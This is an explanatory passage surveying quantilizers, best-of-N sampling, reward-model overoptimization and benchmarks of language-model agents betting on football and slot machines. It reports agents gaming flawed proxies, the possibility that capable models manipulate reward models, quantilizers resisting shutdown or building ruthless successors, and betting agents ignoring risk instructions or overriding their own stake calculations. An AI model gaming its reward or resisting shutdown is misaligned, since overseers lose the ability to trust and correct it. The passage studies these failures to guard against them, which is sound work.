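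These figures come from three simulation runs, and Iyengar calls them preliminary. The gain was also measured in the worst case that the robust policy was designed for, so the policy was bound to do at least as well there. The experiment doesn't show how often a real environment would be bad enough for the gain to make up for the 15 percent.

Shi and Chi tested two robust policies in a gambling game whose odds changed after training. The gambler starts with up to 50 units and tries to reach 50 within 100 coin bets, choosing each stake. Heads wins the bet, and the training coin landed heads 60 percent of the time. Shi and Chi trained the robust policies on 1,000 samples for each combination of balance, stake and step, then compared them with the best ordinary policy for the training coin. They measured the share of 3,000 games each policy won with new coins, whose chance of heads ranged from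 25 to 75 percent.

The ordinary policy did best when the new coin was close to the training coin. It did much worse than the robust policies when the chance of heads was very different, especially below about 50 percent. The comparison slightly favours the ordinary policy, because the researchers calculated that policy from the exact training model but learned the robust policies from samples.

In a separate test, Shi and Chi kept the uncertainty set but removed the penalty for thin data. With 100 samples per combination, the agent without the penalty did worse than the agent with it from every starting balance. Both agents improved with more data, but the penalised agent needed fewer samples to do well. Allowing for a changed coin therefore didn't make up for a poor estimate of the original coin.

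The uncertainty sets also explain why the robust policies behave differently. In the smaller set, the chance of heads can fall from 60 to about 53 percent, so the gambler still has the advantage. In the larger set, it can fall to about 29 percent. With a coin that bad, a gambler who makes small bets has little hope of reaching the target, because the losses add up over many tosses. The best plan is to bet boldly and hope for a few early wins. A gambler who plans for this coin should therefore often bet more per toss than one who trusts the estimate, which wastes some of the advantage if the coin is as good as it was in training.

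## What is gained by picking at random among the better options?

A robust agent allows for errors in its model of the environment, but it still takes whichever action scores best under the worst plausible model. That score may leave out something the agent's owners care about. For example, the owners of a share-trading program may tell it to maximise profit, although they also care about not crashing the market. Profit is then a *proxy*, the measurable objective that an agent optimises in place of the true one.

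In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed an agent that doesn't always take the action with the highest score, the *quantilizer*. It needs a *base distribution*, which is a trusted distribution over actions, such as what people usually do. It then works in three steps:

1. Rank the possible actions by the proxy.
2. Starting from the top, keep actions until they make up a fraction q of the base distribution.
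3. Pick one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to its probability under the base distribution.

The fraction q sets the agent's commitment. With q = 0.1, the agent takes a random action from the top tenth of what people do. At q = 1 it just imitates people, which is its default. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches full-strength optimisation among the actions that people sometimes take.

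The proxy can also be a world model's estimate of how well an action will turn out. Carey (2019) notes in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that researchers working on planning with learned world models independently rediscovered the quantilizer in 2017.

### A limit on hidden costs

Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The kept actions have a total base probability of q, so the quantilizer multiplies each of their probabilities by 1/q to make them add up to one. All other actions get a probability of zero. (If an action straddles the cut-off, the agent keeps only part of its probability.) For every action, therefore,

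Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning any harm that the proxy leaves out. If hidden costs are never negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected hidden cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden cost of the base distribution

The expected hidden harm from a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is at most 10 times that from the people it imitates, and with q = 0.01 it is at most 100 times. The agent doesn't need to know what the hidden harms are.

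Suppose the trading program chooses among 1,000 strategies that human traders use equally often. The strategies' profits are spread evenly from 0 to 100, but the most profitable one would crash the market, at a hidden cost of 1,000. Human traders pick it one time in 1,000, so their expected hidden cost is 1.

| Fraction q | Average profit | Expected hidden cost | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 1 | 49 |
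| 0.5 | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |
| 0.001 (pure optimising) | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

Setting q to 1 instead of 0.1 loses 36, while setting it to 0.01 loses 85.5. Overcommitting does more harm here because, as q falls, there is less profit left to gain but the hidden cost keeps growing. The example is a worst case, though, because the harmful strategy ranks first. If it ranked in the bottom half, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would never pick it.

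The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, announced the proposal in a blog post, *New paper*. According to the post, quantilizing is optimal among the strategies that limit hidden costs in this way. To see why, suppose an agent wants the highest average proxy score, but its expected hidden cost must never exceed 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the costs turn out to be. All of the cost might fall on a single action, so the agent can't take any action more than 1/q times as often as people do. To get the highest average score, it raises the probability of each action to this limit, starting with the highest-scoring one, until the probabilities add up to one, which is what a quantilizer does.

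The agent has to randomise because, if it always took the same action, that action might carry all of the hidden harm. Carey points out that many methods maximise a weighted sum of the proxy and closeness to human behaviour, and that these can also settle on a single action. If the possible actions form a continuum, people take any particular one with probability zero, so the possible harm from settling on one has no limit.

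### When imitating or optimising is safer

Taylor's guarantee assumes that the true value never exceeds the proxy. Carey drops this assumption and asks what true value each strategy can guarantee if the proxy overestimates the true value of people's actions by at most k on average.

If the proxy can overestimate by any amount but underestimate by at most c, a quantilizer guarantees a true value of at least

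average proxy score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

For a suitable q, no other strategy has a better guarantee. In the trading example, k is 1 and c is 0, so with q = 0.1 the guarantee is 95 − 10 = 85.

If the proxy can underestimate by any amount but overestimate by at most c, either pure optimising or pure imitation has the best guarantee. Optimising guarantees at least the highest proxy score minus c, and imitation guarantees at least the average score minus k. The proxy might overestimate every action a quantilizer keeps by c and greatly underestimate the actions it discards. The quantilizer then loses c, as the optimiser does, but starts from a lower score.

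If the proxy can be wrong by any amount in both directions, only imitating people has a guarantee. Any other agent takes some actions more often than people do and others less often. The actions it favours could be terrible and the ones it takes less often wonderful, so that the harms and benefits balance out for people but not for the agent.

The table applies these results to the trading program, with q = 0.1 for the quantilizer.

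| Possible errors in the proxy | Imitation | Quantilizer | Pure optimising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimates without limit, no underestimates | 49 | 85 | −900 |
| Overestimates of up to 20, underestimates without limit | 49 | 75 | 80 |
| Overestimates of up to 60, underestimates without limit | 49 | 35 | 40 |
| Both without limit | 49 | None | None |

The last row matters because an action with far-reaching effects can turn out much better or worse than any proxy indicates. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. Suppose half of what people do is worth 1,000 and the other half −1,000, for reasons the proxy doesn't measure. The average value is zero, but the top tenth of actions by the proxy could all be harmful. That would be bad luck if the hidden effects are unrelated to the proxy, because they should then roughly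 balance out among the top tenth as well.

### Tests with human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed proxy. In Mountain Car, the agent should drive out of a valley to a finish line as fast as possible, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should stay upright and move forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true reward is the score minus a penalty for this trick.

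The experiments used 901 recorded human attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. A neural network learned to imitate either all the attempts or only the top fraction q as ranked by the proxy, with q as low as 0.01. For comparison, a reinforcement learning agent optimised the proxy directly, and it exploited the proxy's flaw every time. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish line, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball.

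The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than the optimiser in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, but those with larger q were barely better than imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

Video Pinball was the only task where the theory gave quantilizers a guarantee, because the hidden penalty can only lower the true reward. But the guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, and Carey's agents learned from a sample of attempts. In Video Pinball, the top 1 percent was about four of 380 games, while in Hopper it was 38 attempts. Smaller values of q didn't clearly raise the game score in Video Pinball, which suggests the networks failed to learn what the best players did differently. With three tasks and five training runs per agent, the experiments support quantilizing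 over optimising a badly flawed proxy, but they don't establish that quantilizing usually beats imitation.

### The base distribution

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If human traders crashed the market one time in ten, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could crash it every time. A neural network that imitates people may also give a small probability to bizarre actions that no person would take. If these make up 0.1 percent of its distribution and score well on the proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 might take only those actions. A very accurate imitator may instead predict almost with certainty what a person would do, which leaves the quantilizer hardly anything to choose from.

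The base distribution also affects whether a quantilizer would seek power, for example by preventing people from shutting it down. Turner and Tadepalli argue in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that many kinds of decision-maker tend to seek power, including quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and bring about any of nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution stays on 90 percent of the time, whatever q is.

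But an agent that picked an outcome at random would also stay on 90 percent of the time, so this example is mainly an argument against uniform base distributions. If people in the agent's position would resist being shut down only one time in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would resist at most one time in 100. MIRI makes a similar point about an agent that might build a second, more ruthless agent to do its work. A quantilizer will rarely do this if it is rare enough in the base distribution.

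### Repeated choices

The guarantee weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes at every step of a long task. With q = 0.5, each step can double the probability of an action, so over 20 steps a particular sequence of actions can become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. Suppose the trading program decides 20 times whether to buy or sell, people do either equally often, and one sequence of trades would crash the market. People would produce that sequence about once in a million tries, but the quantilizer would produce it every time if the proxy gave the higher score to the next trade in the sequence at every step.

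The agent could instead rank complete 20-step plans and quantilize once, which keeps the factor at 2. To get the same limit while quantilizing at each step, it would have to set q to about 0.966, which is nearly imitation. The problem arises when harm depends on a combination of actions. If the steps are separate decisions whose hidden harms add up, doubling the harm from each step only doubles the total.

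Vanessa Kosoy worked out a version for finite MDPs in 2018. It attaches an unknown penalty to each state, and the agent knows only that the penalty averages at most 1 under a base policy. The agent chooses the policy π with the highest value of

expected reward − η × max over s of { share of time π spends in s / share of time the base policy spends in s }

Later steps count for less in these shares, and η sets how much weight the agent gives to hidden penalties. The ratio is much like the coverage coefficient in offline learning.

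Kosoy proved that, if the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, one of the best policies needs no memory of earlier states, although it may have to randomise. An algorithm can find such a policy in polynomial time, so quantilizing an MDP isn't fundamentally harder than solving it normally. However, the agent must already know the MDP, and the penalty can depend only on the current state. To protect against the dangerous sequence of 20 trades, the state would have to record all earlier trades, which would take about two million states. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) also studies quantilizing over many steps, but it requires the designer to supply the agent's threshold and leaves open how the agent could adjust it from experience.

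### Taking the best of N samples

LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but developers of language models often use a close relative, *best-of-N sampling*. A base model writes N responses to the same request, a *reward model* scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The reward model has usually learned from people's choices between pairs of responses, and its score is a proxy for what people want.

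Best-of-N sampling obeys the quantilizer's bound with q = 1/N. It can return a particular response only if the base model writes it at least once in N tries, and the chance of that is at most N times the chance of writing it in a single try. For the same bound, though, it scores lower than a quantilizer. If the trading program drew ten strategies at random and used the most profitable one, its average profit would be about 91, compared with 95 for a quantilizer with q = 0.1, and the expected hidden cost would be about 10 for both.

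In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far one can optimise a proxy before the true reward falls. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels to serve as proxies, then picked responses with the proxies and treated the large model's score as the true reward.

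Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model. For best-of-N sampling the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so d grows very slowly with N. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true reward closely follows

αd − βd²

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the best value. A bettor's growth rate follows the same kind of parabola as the stake rises. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000 well.

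The table shows what the formula implies for a proxy that works best with 32 samples.

| Samples N | d as a multiple of the best d | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 32 | 1 | 100% |
| 750 | 1.5 | 75% |
| 60,000 | 2 | 0% |

The two mistakes are symmetric in d but not in the number of samples. Using an eighth of the best number loses a quarter of the gain, while using too many loses that much only at about 23 times the best number. By this measure, taking too many samples is the less harmful mistake. But as in betting, only overshooting can lose more than the entire possible gain. Beyond 60,000 samples, the responses would be worse than the base model's own.

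Gao and colleagues think the true reward falls mainly because of responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random noise in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. If the noise is independent of the true reward and both follow normal distributions, it only makes the true reward rise less than the proxy score, as with the optimizer's curse.

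Larger proxies had a smaller β, so one could optimise them further. Gao and colleagues also trained language models against the proxies with reinforcement learning, and the fitted curve was then αd − βd log d. Penalising divergence from the base model had the same effect as stopping training early, and it didn't increase the true reward at a given divergence, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

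These experiments leave out any gap between the large model's judgements and what people want. Gao and colleagues also caution that their curves may not hold for more capable models, which could learn to manipulate the proxy on purpose.

### Keeping the gains from more samples

Later work has explained part of this pattern and looked for ways to avoid the fall. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a reward model's error ε as the square root of its average squared error on the base model's responses. Let w be the number of times more likely a method makes a given response than the base model does. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the responses that the method returns is at most

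ε × √(average of w² under the base model)

For best-of-N sampling, w averages 1 and never exceeds N, so the average of w² is at most N and the error is at most ε√N. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues show that the regret is at most a constant times

C log(1/ε)/N + ε√N

provided that N isn't too small. C is a coverage coefficient, which is low if the base model often writes good responses. The first term falls as N grows, because the samples are more likely to include a good response. The second rises, because they are also more likely to include one that the reward model badly overestimates. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, and leaving out the constant, the sum is 0.56 for 100 samples, 0.31 for 440, 0.36 for 1,000 and 1.00 for 10,000.

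This is an upper limit, but Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the regret really does grow with √N, apart from logarithmic factors. They then propose *inference-time pessimism*, which returns each response with probability

base probability × max(0, score − λ)/β

Here β sets how cautious the method is, and λ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to one. Responses that score below λ never appear, much as with a quantilizer. Above the threshold, a quantilizer multiplies all base probabilities by the same factor, while inference-time pessimism favours higher scores. In practice, the program draws N responses to estimate λ and then accepts or rejects each one at random. Drawing more responses brings the output closer to the intended distribution without making the method more committed, because β controls commitment separately.

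The next table compares three methods that can make a response at most 10 times as likely, when the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

| Method | Average score | Limit on the average error |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 90.9 | 2.3 ε |
| Inference-time pessimism | 93.3 | 2.6 ε |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 95.0 | 3.2 ε |

The quantilizer scores highest because it is the best rule when the agent only limits how much more likely any response can become. Inference-time pessimism is the best rule for a given limit on the average error. To meet the same limit of 2.6 ε, a quantilizer would need q = 0.15 and would average only 92.5. The right way to randomise therefore depends on what one knows about the proxy's errors.

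With a well-chosen β, the regret of inference-time pessimism is at most a constant times ε√C, and Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee much better. Best-of-N sampling can't always match this bound, even with the best N. But the right β depends on ε and C, which are usually unknown.

The experiments compared best-of-N sampling with inference-time pessimism on school mathematics, harder mathematics, and a test of mathematics and chemistry knowledge, using four reward models. The tests of Phi-3-Mini, a small model, used 8,192 samples and the best β found. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, with the smallest reward model, best-of-N sampling lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to the base model, while inference-time pessimism raised it by 0.9 percent. With the largest reward model, best-of-N sampling raised accuracy by 13.1 percent, and inference-time pessimism raised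 it by 12.4 percent.

Inference-time pessimism had the higher average in 8 of the 12 combinations of test and reward model, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours inference-time pessimism, because the researchers tuned β but not N. They suggest that best-of-N sampling did well because each answer was either right or wrong. Their theory predicts that best-of-N sampling is nearly optimal in that situation with a suitable N.

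### Penalising unusual responses

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) object that inference-time pessimism is too conservative, because it penalises all departures from the base model alike, even those the reward model judges correctly. They instead subtract a penalty from each response's score. A small neural network learns to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical responses, and the penalty is its prediction error, which tends to be larger for unusual responses.

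They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, on the harder mathematics test MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. They trained the penalty network only on GSM8K problems.

| Test | Reward model alone, best N | Reward model alone, N = 512 | Reward model with penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
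|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the harm from taking many samples. Ignoring the reward model's score and picking the response with the smallest penalty beat using the score alone on all three tests. On two of them it also beat combining the score with the penalty, evidently because the score was a poor guide there. The combination worked best on GSM8K, where the score was more useful.

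### How far to optimise with more data

A proxy that has learned from more data should be safe to optimise further. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how much further, for a proxy that has learned from M comparisons between pairs of responses. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and each response is relevant to a given request with probability p. If a method's divergence from the base model is at most K, its expected gain in true reward is at most

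σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the request. Even a method that reads the data perfectly can only pick the best of these. The largest of n normal draws grows only with √(log n), as in the optimizer's curse. A method also can't gain much while staying close to the base model, which explains the K.

Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM). Since the divergence of best-of-N sampling is about log N − 1, ten times as many comparisons would justify about ten times as many samples. A smaller K leaves some of the data's information unused, while a larger one risks over-optimising the proxy. That risk depends on how the proxy treats uncertainty. If the proxy is each response's average true reward given the comparisons, as in one of their proofs, optimising it further never lowers the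 expected true reward.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true rewards and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true reward each proxy reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, with noise-free comparisons, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80 percent for √M and 57 percent for M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0 percent, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the comparisons were noisy.

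The data clearly support slow growth, but its exact form is less certain. With p = 1, the theoretical limit rises by only 37 percent between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also used the true rewards to find each peak, so achieving the measured gains would require knowing exactly when to stop.

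## Do language-model agents stake too much?

A language-model agent can build a forecasting model and choose how much to stake on each bet. In *KellyBench* (April 2026), Grady, Parker and colleagues had five language models bet through the 2023–24 season of the Premier League, England's top football division. The agents' goal was to maximise the long-run growth of their money, which calls for the Kelly stake if their forecasts are right.

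Each agent started with the equivalent of £100,000. It had match records going back to 1993, player statistics and past odds, and it wrote its own code to forecast results. On each of 120 matchdays it saw the bookmakers' odds, placed its bets and then received the results. It had to place at least one bet per matchday, which could be as small as a penny. The researchers ran each model five times.

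| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs that lost everything | Log loss above the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 0.080 |

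Every model lost money on average. Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit, and 6 lost everything. The last column compares forecasts on the bets the agents placed. Log loss measures forecasting error, so a positive figure means the agent's probabilities were worse than those implied by the odds.

Grady and colleagues conclude that the losses came mainly from poor predictions and that poor staking often made the losses worse. In the table, the models with the worst forecasts lost the most, which fits this conclusion, but five models are too few to establish a pattern.

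The task was hard for people too. A person with two years' experience of modelling football had a week to prepare and made 5.1 percent on 39 bets. Even if that person's probabilities were right, the same bets would lose money 38 percent of the time. All the runs covered the same season, so its surprises affected every agent. Newer models have since replaced all five.

### Betting on a model worse than the market

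Suppose the odds are fair and an agent stakes full Kelly on its own probabilities *p*. Let *q* be the probabilities implied by the odds and *p*\* the true ones. The agent in effect spreads its money over the possible outcomes in proportion to *p*, so if outcome x occurs, its wealth changes by a factor of p(x)/q(x). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the true probabilities gives the identity that Grady and colleagues use:

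expected log growth = D(p\*‖q) − D(p\*‖p)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term measures how far the market's odds are from the truth, and the second measures how far the agent's forecasts are. The agent's money therefore grows only if its forecasts are closer to the truth than the market's odds, and even very good forecasts lose money if the odds are slightly more accurate.

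Staking less than full Kelly can change this. It in effect moves the agent's probabilities towards the market's. Suppose a team has a 55 percent chance of winning and the market offers even money, which implies 50 percent. The table shows log growth per bet for three agents.

| Agent's probability | Full Kelly | Quarter Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0050 | 0.0022 |
| 65% | −0.0162 | 0.0047 |
| 45% | −0.0151 | −0.0028 |

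The last two agents' estimates are both off by 10 percentage points, and the agents lose about the same amount at full Kelly. The agent that estimates 65 percent bets on the right side but stakes three times too much, so it would be profitable with a smaller stake. A smaller stake would only slow the losses of the agent that estimates 45 percent, because it bets on the wrong side. Both agents forecast worse than the market, so we can't tell them apart using the log-loss figures in *KellyBench*.

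The real odds also included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3 percent, so an agent needed forecasts good enough to cover that as well.

The identity also gives a rough idea of how cautiously the better agents bet. GPT-5.4 placed 115 bets on average. With its log-loss gap of 0.016, a full-Kelly bettor would have about 16 percent of its money left after that many bets, even without the margin. GPT-5.4 kept 92 percent on average, so it probably staked far less than a full-Kelly bettor with the same forecasts would have, but still more than was best for forecasts with no edge.

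In one Claude Opus 4.6 run, a cautious staking rule still produced a large bet. On the first matchday, Burnley, a newly promoted team, played Manchester City, the reigning champions. The agent's forecasting model gave Burnley a 40 percent chance of winning, while the odds implied 12.5 percent. Full Kelly staking on the model's forecast would have put 32 percent of the agent's money on Burnley, although the best stake was zero if the odds were right. The agent staked a quarter of the full Kelly amount, about 8 percent of its money, and lost.

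In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent had no general method for handling promoted teams such as Luton, which had no Premier League matches in the records. This is another case of thin coverage, and it is worse for a bettor, who bets most where the forecast differs most from the odds.

### What happened to the Kelly stake

Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, but many didn't use it when they placed their bets. In nine runs the agent used neither Kelly nor any other principled rule. In seven runs the agent wrote code to calculate Kelly stakes but never used it.

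In one of these, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for quarter Kelly, but repeated formatting errors in its commands kept it from using the function to bet. A garbled command eventually staked 98 percent of its money, about £114,000, on a match between Burnley and Luton. The stake was disastrous, but it is evidence of difficulty using software, not of a willingness to take risks. Another Kimi run is better evidence of overcommitment, because the agent overrode its own Kelly calculation and staked everything on its last bet. In another run, Gemini 3.1 Pro put 38 percent of its money on thirteen bets on the second matchday and never recovered.

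Some mistakes made the stakes smaller. In the one profitable Gemini run, the agent calculated its stakes from a fixed sum instead of its current wealth, so its bets didn't grow as it won.

A few runs of the two strongest models became more cautious after poor results. One Claude Opus 4.6 run lowered its Kelly fraction from 0.25 to 0.15 after a series of losses. The run that had backed Burnley rebuilt its forecasting model to lean towards the bookmakers' odds. Its money had fallen to 61 percent of the starting sum, but it finished the season almost level. One GPT-5.4 run found that its log loss was 0.974, slightly worse than the market's 0.971. It then bet only a penny on 60 percent of matchdays, and an agent that has to bet without an edge can hardly do better than that.

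Runs that kept adapting to new results lost 11 percent on average, compared with 70 percent for runs that never adapted. But the stronger models adapted more often, and adapting could mean better forecasts, smaller stakes or both. Grady and colleagues gave three Claude Opus 4.6 runs a good-practice checklist developed with professional bettors. These runs lost 0.7 percent on average, but the checklist covered forecasting as well as staking.

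### Later models at the World Cup

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four agents, using somewhat newer models, on all 104 matches in June and July 2026. The agents could search the web and stake up to $100 in play money on each match. They made their forecasts before the matches were played, so they couldn't have remembered the results, as agents in *KellyBench* might have.

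The agents agreed on the most likely outcome in 92 percent of matches, but their returns differed widely. None beat the market on the Brier score, another measure of forecasting error, although the best came very close.

| Agent | Bets | Average stake | Return on money staked | Share of bets against the market's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $21 | −18.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $27 | +8.0% | 36% |
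| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $84 | +3.7% | 14% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 104 | $61 | +10.3% | 5% |

Claude placed the smallest stakes and had the worst return. It looked up the odds for every match but bet against the favourite more than half the time, and it staked more when it was less confident. Its bets against the favourite lost 24 percent. GPT-5.5 and Gemini also lost money on such bets, while Grok made a profit on the only five it placed.

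Grok's stakes tracked its confidence most closely, with a correlation of 0.85, a pattern Ding and colleagues call Kelly-like. But a Kelly stake depends heavily on the bettor's claimed edge over the market, and Grok's stakes correlated only weakly with its claimed edge, at 0.13.

These results don't show that any agent staked too much. Each match came with a new $100, so losses didn't reduce what an agent could stake later. An agent that wants the highest expected profit should therefore stake the whole $100 whenever it has an edge. Favourites also won more often than their odds implied, and staking $100 on every favourite made $1,041, more than any agent made.

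Models also differ in smaller tests. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) tested them in a forecasting game with play money. Qwen 3 Max sized its bets much like a Kelly bettor, except in one round, when it staked the minimum on every question. Grok 4 and Mistral Large 2 sometimes bet too much and sometimes too little.

### The same forecasts with different stakes

To study staking alone, a researcher has to keep the forecasts fixed. In July 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues did this in *Beyond Forecasting* by replaying their own agent's recorded forecasts under several rules for choosing trades and stakes. The agent trades on Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens.

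| Rule | Trades | Total staked | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every claimed edge | 58 | $580 | −10.7% |
| The same trades, with stakes proportional to the claimed edge | 58 | $580 | −55.5% |
| $10 on trades that passed a set of checks | 42 | $420 | −4.7% |
| Quarter Kelly on those trades | 42 | $820 | +15.9% |

Staking in proportion to the claimed edge made the loss five times as large, even though the total stake was the same. The agent's largest claimed edges were evidently among its worst forecasts, as the optimizer's curse would predict. After checks removed trades with old prices, low confidence, too few buyers and sellers, or too much money staked on one event, placing larger stakes on larger edges turned a small loss into a profit.

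With at most 58 trades, a few lucky or unlucky ones could account for much of this. The replay also measures only how well each rule divided money between trades. Doubling every stake would double the profit and the money staked, leaving the return unchanged, so the return can't show whether the stakes were too large overall.

Wang and colleagues also describe Prediction Arena, a 2026 test in which six models traded on another prediction market for 57 days with $10,000 each. All six lost between 16 and 31 percent. The models often ignored instructions about risk, but limits built into the trading software did constrain them.

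### Games where the best stake is zero

A game with known odds removes the need to forecast. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models $100 each to play a simulated slot machine. The machine paid three times the stake with a probability of 30 percent. Each dollar staked therefore lost 10 cents on average, so a player who wanted to keep its money should have quit immediately.

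When every stake was $10, between 0 and 3.1 percent of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When the models could choose any stake from $5 to $100, between 5 and 72 percent did. These figures include games in which the prompt didn't give the odds. The wider range of stakes also makes bankruptcy easier by itself.

Lee and colleagues therefore ran another test in which they gave three of the models the odds and the payout. In some games every bet was a fixed amount, and in others the model could bet any amount up to that. Letting the models choose raised the bankruptcy rate at all four amounts tested, by between 7 and 45 percentage points, even though it allowed smaller bets.

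A further test with Llama-3.1-8B helps explain this. The researchers gave the model a little more freedom in each version of the game.

| Freedom to choose the stake | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| None, always $70 | 2% |
| Chosen once, up to $70 | 5% |
| Chosen every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| Chosen every round, up to $100 | 80% |

With a fixed stake, the model usually stopped after its first loss. When it could change its stake, it played about 16 rounds. Much of the harm therefore came from continuing to play a losing game, even with moderate stakes. Models also tended to stake a larger share of their remaining money after a loss, while models in the more successful *KellyBench* runs staked a smaller share.

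This is the clearest evidence of overcommitment in these studies, because better forecasts couldn't have justified the bets. But all six models were small or lower-cost, and newer ones have since replaced them. The results may also depend a good deal on the prompt. In a related investment game, asking the models to set a profit goal roughly doubled bankruptcies, while telling them to maximise expected value reduced the harm from letting them choose their stakes.

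Agents can also hold back. In *Interactive Benchmarks* (March 2026), six language models played poker against a program that always bet everything and another that folded whenever it could. The models folded between 80 and 90 percent of their hands, and all six made a profit. The program that bet everything lost 3,321 chips per hand, while the one that folded lost 20. Both programs played extreme strategies, so their results are weak evidence about moderate errors.

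### Acting against a stated belief

An agent can also be asked for its forecast before it acts. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, did this in October 2026 with decisions that have only two options, acting and holding back. Let A be the cost of acting when it turns out to be unnecessary, and H the cost of holding back when action was needed. If the agent thinks action is needed with probability *p*, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)A for acting and *p*H for holding back. It should therefore act when

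p ≥ A/(A + H)

In one example, a university can offer support to a student who might drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the university should offer support if the chance of dropping out is at least 9.1 percent.

When six small models released in 2026 answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. Mentioning the costs also changed their probabilities, although the evidence was the same. When reasoning step by step, the three most consistent models contradicted themselves in only 5 to 8 percent of decisions.

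Yamin and colleagues then trained the models to keep their original probabilities and apply the rule. Three of the trained models misapplied it in fewer than 2 percent of cases when they reasoned step by step and the costs came in a familiar form, but they did worse when the problem described the costs in a new way. A further round of training taught models to decline to decide when a cost was missing, something they had rarely detected before.

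The error rate combines needless action with needless inaction, so it doesn't show whether the models overcommit. The training also doesn't improve poor forecasts. A *KellyBench* agent with this training would bet more consistently with its own probabilities, and would lose more if those were less accurate than the market's.

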